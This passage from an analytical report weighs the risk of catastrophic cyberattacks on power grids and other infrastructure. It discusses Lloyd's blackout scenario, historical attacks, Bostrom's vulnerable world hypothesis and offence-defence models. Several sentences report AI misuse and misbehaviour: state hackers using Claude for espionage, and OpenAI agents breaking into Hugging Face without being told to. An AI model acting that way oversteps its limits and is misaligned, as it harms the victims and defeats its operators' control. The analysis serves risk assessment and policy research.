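The best-known earlier estimate is *Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's published in 2015 with researchers at Cambridge. According to Insurance Journal, the report describes a scenario in which hackers black out 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. The attack would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of that.

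Lloyd's scenario affects about as many people as GovAI's $100 billion scenario, but its mildest version costs about $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's. Part of the difference is probably the length of the outage, since Lloyd's expects some areas to wait weeks for power. If Lloyd's is right about costs, a smaller or shorter blackout would be enough to cause $100 billion of damage.

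Lloyd's says much less about whether anyone could carry out such an attack. In its scenario, malware damages about 50 generators and the grid collapses. American researchers wrecked a generator in a 2007 test by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step, but they had switched off its protective equipment first. An attacker would have to switch off that equipment remotely at dozens of power stations. Sandworm tried to disable the protective relays at a single substation and failed.

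The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020), which helped to write the scenario, describes it as a stress test that "speculates" on the effects of such an attack. The centre also wrote a British version, in which a well-resourced attack cuts off between 9 million and 13 million customers. Stress tests help insurers check whether they could pay the claims, but they are poor evidence that the event is likely, because the event is chosen in advance.

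Lloyd's considered the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely, and it did attach a likelihood, a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200 (Fortune, 2015). If 1 in 200 is read as a 0.5 per cent chance each year, the expected cost of the mildest version would be about $1.2 billion a year. But European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, so the figure looks more like an industry convention than a forecast.

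The record is still too short to test these estimates. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official thought the threat was growing. If Lloyd's figure were exactly right, there would still have been a 95 per cent chance of eleven years without such an attack.

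### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

AI developers use damage thresholds to decide when a model needs costly safeguards, but they don't agree on the amount. Halstead and Righetti note that OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage, while California's law on frontier AI uses $1 billion.

GovAI concludes that the ability to enable a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for safeguards against that scenario. An AI system that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a developer that waited for this ability to appear would act too late. Top-tier states may already be able to organise the attack, but outside a war the fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

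GovAI thinks $10 billion in damage is a more useful threshold because it would take both a smaller attack and an easier kind of attack. If costs rise in proportion to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. An attacker who needs only a day doesn't have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or keep stopping engineers from restoring power. The NotPetya cyberattack also did about this much damage, though by different means.

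Even this threshold is about 1,200 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, far beyond anything in the record. A developer might reasonably want an earlier warning, such as a test of whether a model can take over several simulated utilities at once while defenders try to stop it.

The argument also depends on large operations remaining difficult to organise after the individual steps become easy. That was true of human teams but may not be true of AI agents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and hackers used ARTEX against thousands of organisations in a single campaign. Neither case involved equipment like a power station's, and most of the ARTEX attempts failed. But if one person with enough computing power can run a hundred intrusions at once, the gap between a $10 billion attack and a $100 billion attack could be much smaller than it appears from the grid study.

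## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares fifteen cases. The last column gives a judgement on whether restricting access to a specialised tool could have prevented or reduced the harm.

| Case | Who | Aim | Harm | What limited the harm | Would control of access have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Student | Showing that security was poor | Thousands of machines stopped working | The worm had no destructive code | No, he wrote it himself |
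| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Student | Free internet access, by his account | Ruined documents around the world | It needed people to open an attachment | No |
| Sasser, 2004 | Teenager | Probably showing his skill | Disruption at many companies | He added no destructive code | No |
| Conficker, 2008 | Criminals | Money | Ten million hijacked machines, little damage | Fear of attention and arrest | No |
| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Russian military hackers | Disruption, then probably lasting damage | Outages of one to six hours | Staff closed breakers by hand | No |
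| WannaCry, 2017 | North Koreans, according to American prosecutors | Ransom | Probably billions of dollars | A kill switch | Yes, it used a stolen exploit |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military hackers | Damage to Ukraine | Roughly $10 billion | It did not search the internet for new networks | Partly, since it also used stolen passwords |
| Moore County, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | 45,000 customers without power, one death | Repairs within days | No |
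| Tacoma, 2022 | Two burglars | A cash register | At least 14,000 customers without power | Repairs, then arrest | No |
| Baltimore plot, 2023 | Two neo-Nazis | Destroying a city | None | An FBI informant | No |
| Spying through Claude, 2025 | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Espionage | A handful of break-ins | False results, then closed accounts | Yes |
| Polish grid, 2025 | Russian state hackers, according to every published attribution | Sabotage | Broken controllers, no blackout | Power kept flowing, and staff had backups | No |
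| Berlin arson, 2026 | Far-left group, by its own claim | Harming the fossil fuel industry | 100,000 people without power, many for days | The damage was local | No |
| ARTEX campaigns, 2026 | State groups and criminals | Spying and money | Break-ins and stolen data | Most attempts failed | Partly, since attackers had open models and stolen accounts |
| French refrigerators, 2026 | Iranian unit, according to France | Ruining food | About 700 sites, at least 15 fires | Each site had little to lose | No |

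The table mostly covers well-documented cases, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is. It is more useful for comparing what people wanted to do with what they were able to do.

The people who most wanted destruction were usually the least able to cause it. Russell and Clendaniel hoped to ruin Baltimore, but police arrested them before anyone lost power. Some of the most capable groups held back, including Conficker's makers and the NSA. Much of the harm was incidental. Morris didn't mean to stop anyone's computer, and WannaCry's makers were after ransoms when their attack led hospitals to cancel appointments.

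Several cases don't fit. The Berlin arsonists had no known hacking skill, yet they cut power for longer than Sandworm did. Sandworm was capable and had little reason for restraint in Ukraine, but its blackouts were short. Sven Jaschan was an amateur with a powerful worm, and he held back. The hackers who attacked the French refrigerators apparently did about what they intended.

The gap between willing and able people may not have a deep cause. Suppose one person in a million wants mass destruction, one in 10,000 could bring it about, and the two traits are unrelated. Among eight billion people, we would expect fewer than one to have both. If a new tool made one person in a hundred able, we would expect 80. These numbers are invented, but they show how the pattern could disappear without anyone becoming more malicious, which makes it less reassuring than it looks.

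In four of the cases, the attackers relied on a powerful tool that someone else had made, so controlling access to it would have mattered. In the other cases, they wrote their own code, used a common object or got in with a factory-set password.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A ball can't be put back once it is drawn, because a technology can't be uninvented. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

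His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- there is no reliable way to solve the most serious problems of cooperation between states;
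- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

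Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing. Explaining why would have spread the secret, but few would have listened without an explanation. Somebody else would soon have made the discovery too. Governments could have tried to ban physics or confiscate glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant police surveillance.

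The more damage a weapon does per use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

The argument is strongest for weapons like that disease. For "easy nukes" it depends more on the size of the apocalyptic residual, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Humpal's count of extremist attacks on American infrastructure points to a lower figure, roughly 400 cases a year if the rate were the same worldwide. Most of those attackers tried not to hurt anyone.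 If one in a hundred would have destroyed a city given the means, the world would lose about four cities a year. That would be appalling, but governments would have some time to respond.

Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people in the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because he is very unsure how many attackers a future weapon would require.

### The surveillance it seems to invite

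Most objections concern the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He describes one form this policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings, and officers examine anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

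The system would mostly flag innocent people. If one person in a million is a real plotter and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Police would have to do much more checking to reach even that ratio.

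He also lists dangers that his critics might raise. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual lives or opinions. A bad ideology could take over a world government, with no rival state left to oppose it. He does not reach an overall judgement in the paper on whether the protection outweighs these dangers.

Another objection is that a system that lets governments watch everyone would do little to stop governments themselves. States or their hackers were behind both destructive worms of 2017 and the cyberattacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids. The system's operators would also have to keep secrets better than the NSA did. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance may not help against states and could even make conflict between them worse. This is why he also wants global governance, but he doesn't explain how states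 that cannot agree to stop hacking each other would agree to that.

Bostrom argues that a government that waits for a black ball to appear before building anything so intrusive may be too late, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning might be only hours or days. He considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would still make oppression more likely. His argument against waiting holds only if the danger arrives suddenly. AI companies and governments have had months of warning about hacking ability, though they have not always used that time well.

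Bostrom also describes much narrower measures, such as background checks for people in certain laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. Vetted access to Claude Mythos follows the same idea. Restricting access this way is far less intrusive than putting a camera around everyone's neck, but it works only while a few suppliers control the dangerous ability, and open-weight models could end that control within months.

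### Is mass destruction rare because few people want it?

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of this claim, because it wanted to kill large numbers of people and had unusual resources. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a war would soon end the world. By the mid-1990s the cult had thousands of followers, some with scientific training, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Japanese police left it largely alone for years, partly because the law protected it as a religious organisation.

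The cult tried biological weapons first, and as far as anyone knows, its attempts harmed nobody. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and built a plant meant to produce it by the tonne. In June 1994, its members killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Asahara had wanted destruction on a far larger scale.

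Aum wanted to kill on a vast scale and had money and scientists. It failed to reach its aim because weapons of mass destruction turned out to be much harder to make and use effectively than its leaders expected. So the case supports the view that difficulty has protected people from those who want to kill on that scale.

Bostrom names only Aum and al-Qaeda as terrorist groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks both would probably have used them. Other groups may have tried without being discovered, but very few have made a comparable effort. There have been so few attempts because few groups want these weapons, and those attempts fell short because the weapons are hard to acquire.

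Without the difficulty, two such groups in a generation would be a small threat if devastation required hundreds of separate attacks, but an enormous one if a single attack were enough. It is therefore risky to generalise from power grids and worms to biological weapons. A blackout ends when engineers restore the power, and a worm runs out of unpatched machines, but an infectious disease could keep spreading long after its makers were dead or in prison.

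Aum also shows that a malicious group can need more than advice. It had educated people and could buy equipment, but it still had to do difficult physical work in secret. A chatbot might have corrected some of its mistakes, but it could not have done that work. Writing malware involves no such physical stage, so AI could remove more of the difficulty.

### Does defence catch up?

Big worms became rare after Microsoft made updates automatic, which suggests that defenders eventually adapt. Scholars of war discuss such questions in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defend. An old rule of thumb is that an attacking army needs three times the defender's strength to break through.

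Such ratios don't show the effect of scale. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more but the ratio between their investments stays the same. If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, attackers can walk around the end of it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and attackers can no longer walk around it.

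They apply this to software with a simple model. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws, for *A* and *D* no larger than *N*, is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect to find 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Better tools therefore help the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every opening and has the advantage at each one.

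Missile defence is the main counterexample. If ten interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of stopping one of ten missiles, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred on each side, twenty get through. More investment keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors around a ship.

The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. The second assumption is weaker, because WannaCry infected computers that hadn't been patched. The model covers only zero-days, but it is easy to extend to known flaws that owners haven't repaired. The table shows how many of the ten flaws the attacker can still use if owners repair only some of those the defender finds.

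| Flaws each side finds | Owners repair all | Owners repair half | Owners repair one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

If owners repair half of the flaws or fewer, the attacker's total never falls, however good both sides become at finding flaws. Home computers and phones that update themselves are fairly close to the column where owners repair everything. Much of the equipment on a power grid is closer to the last column, and owners often keep it for decades. If a utility installs a controller this year and keeps it for twenty years, it will still be in use in 2046, when attackers will have far better tools.

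So the history of worms is good evidence that defence can catch up in widely used software, but it gives little reason to expect the same on the grid. Even in software, catching up took years, as Conficker showed.

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2025) doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. If AI made all hacking and security work cheaper, defenders might gain because they now spend more than attackers. But attackers might use the savings to attack more often, and victims might lose more data while suffering fewer long shutdowns. Which side that would favour depends on which harm matters more.

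Speed can also hurt defenders. A hurried patch may break the system it was meant to protect, while attackers usually care less about mistakes. Lohn therefore wants governments to fund ways to patch machines without switching them off, and software that engineers can prove to be secure. Even a very advanced AI could not break a correct proof, although it might attack the hardware or anything else the proof relies on.

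Owners can also protect equipment they can't repair by disconnecting it from the internet, slowing down suspicious connections, or requiring a person to confirm dangerous commands. Lohn recommends keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, which ended the Ukrainian blackouts. But AI may weaken this defence. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) warns that companies may build control systems with no console for a human operator, and that people may forget how to run the systems that still have one.

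### Where the analogy with AI is weak

The older cases each involved a tool for one job. EternalBlue let attackers into Windows machines but was useless against a substation's breakers. Defenders could usually concentrate on repairing one kind of system. A general AI model can help with malware, fraud and planning a physical attack, so an improvement in one model may raise several risks at once.

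AI can also provide skill and labour together. The leak of EternalBlue gave amateurs an exploit but not the labour to build a worm around it. A gang can hire people, but skilled ones are scarce and any of them may talk to the police. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of a cyberattack used to need skilled operators, and that AI could lead to far more attacks by removing this bottleneck. It cites a 2017 study in which Ablon and Bogart found that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers stayed up to date for only about three years.

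If AI supplies the skill and labour that amateurs lack, the early worms will be a poor guide to what amateurs can do. They would still be some evidence of what amateurs want, because AI doesn't supply a motive. In early 2025 Lohn thought AI was often too unreliable to give much help to people with little skill. That judgement is now out of date for some kinds of hacking. Claude Mythos has since taken over a weakly defended simulated company network on its own.

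Serious harm from AI does not always require a malicious actor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, whereas Morris's worm followed his instructions, even though it did more damage than he intended. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks and separated deliberate attacks with AI from dangerous abilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. On average, the experts gave the dangerous abilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions.

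There is some reason to doubt that figure. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89 per cent. The risks overlap, so the real total would be lower, and the respondents may have had trouble judging each risk separately. The distinction between the categories is more useful than the percentages, because the history of malicious actors provides evidence about deliberate attacks but little about accidents with autonomous agents.

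The analogy also leaves out what AI does for defenders. EternalBlue was of little use for protecting computers once Microsoft knew about the flaw, but an AI model that finds a way into a program can also help the program's developers find and fix the flaw. Mozilla used AI this way with Firefox. Defenders can also run large models on their own servers, while an attacker who wants to stay hidden inside someone else's network may have to use a small one.

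Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says AI has traditionally helped defenders respond to attacks in real time, but warns that newer models may help attackers more. Lohn's emphasis seems to have changed. In May 2025 he thought layered defences, in which an intruder has to get past several barriers, looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic described the spying operation run through Claude, he warned that AI-assisted hacking threatened this strategy, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

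An article in Lawfare argues that AI will make the least difference when state hackers attack large, rich organisations, because those organisations have more data to train their defences. On this view, small organisations have the most to fear. Lohn, however, expects that AI's help with writing secure code and setting up systems may benefit smaller companies more, because large ones already employ skilled teams.

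Events in 2004 suggest how Lohn could turn out to be right. Microsoft turned on the firewall and the updates for Windows users that year, though most of them had not become better at security. A small waterworks is unlikely to hire someone to run an AI security system, but it might get such a system if the manufacturer built it into the next controller. The old controllers would still be running without it.
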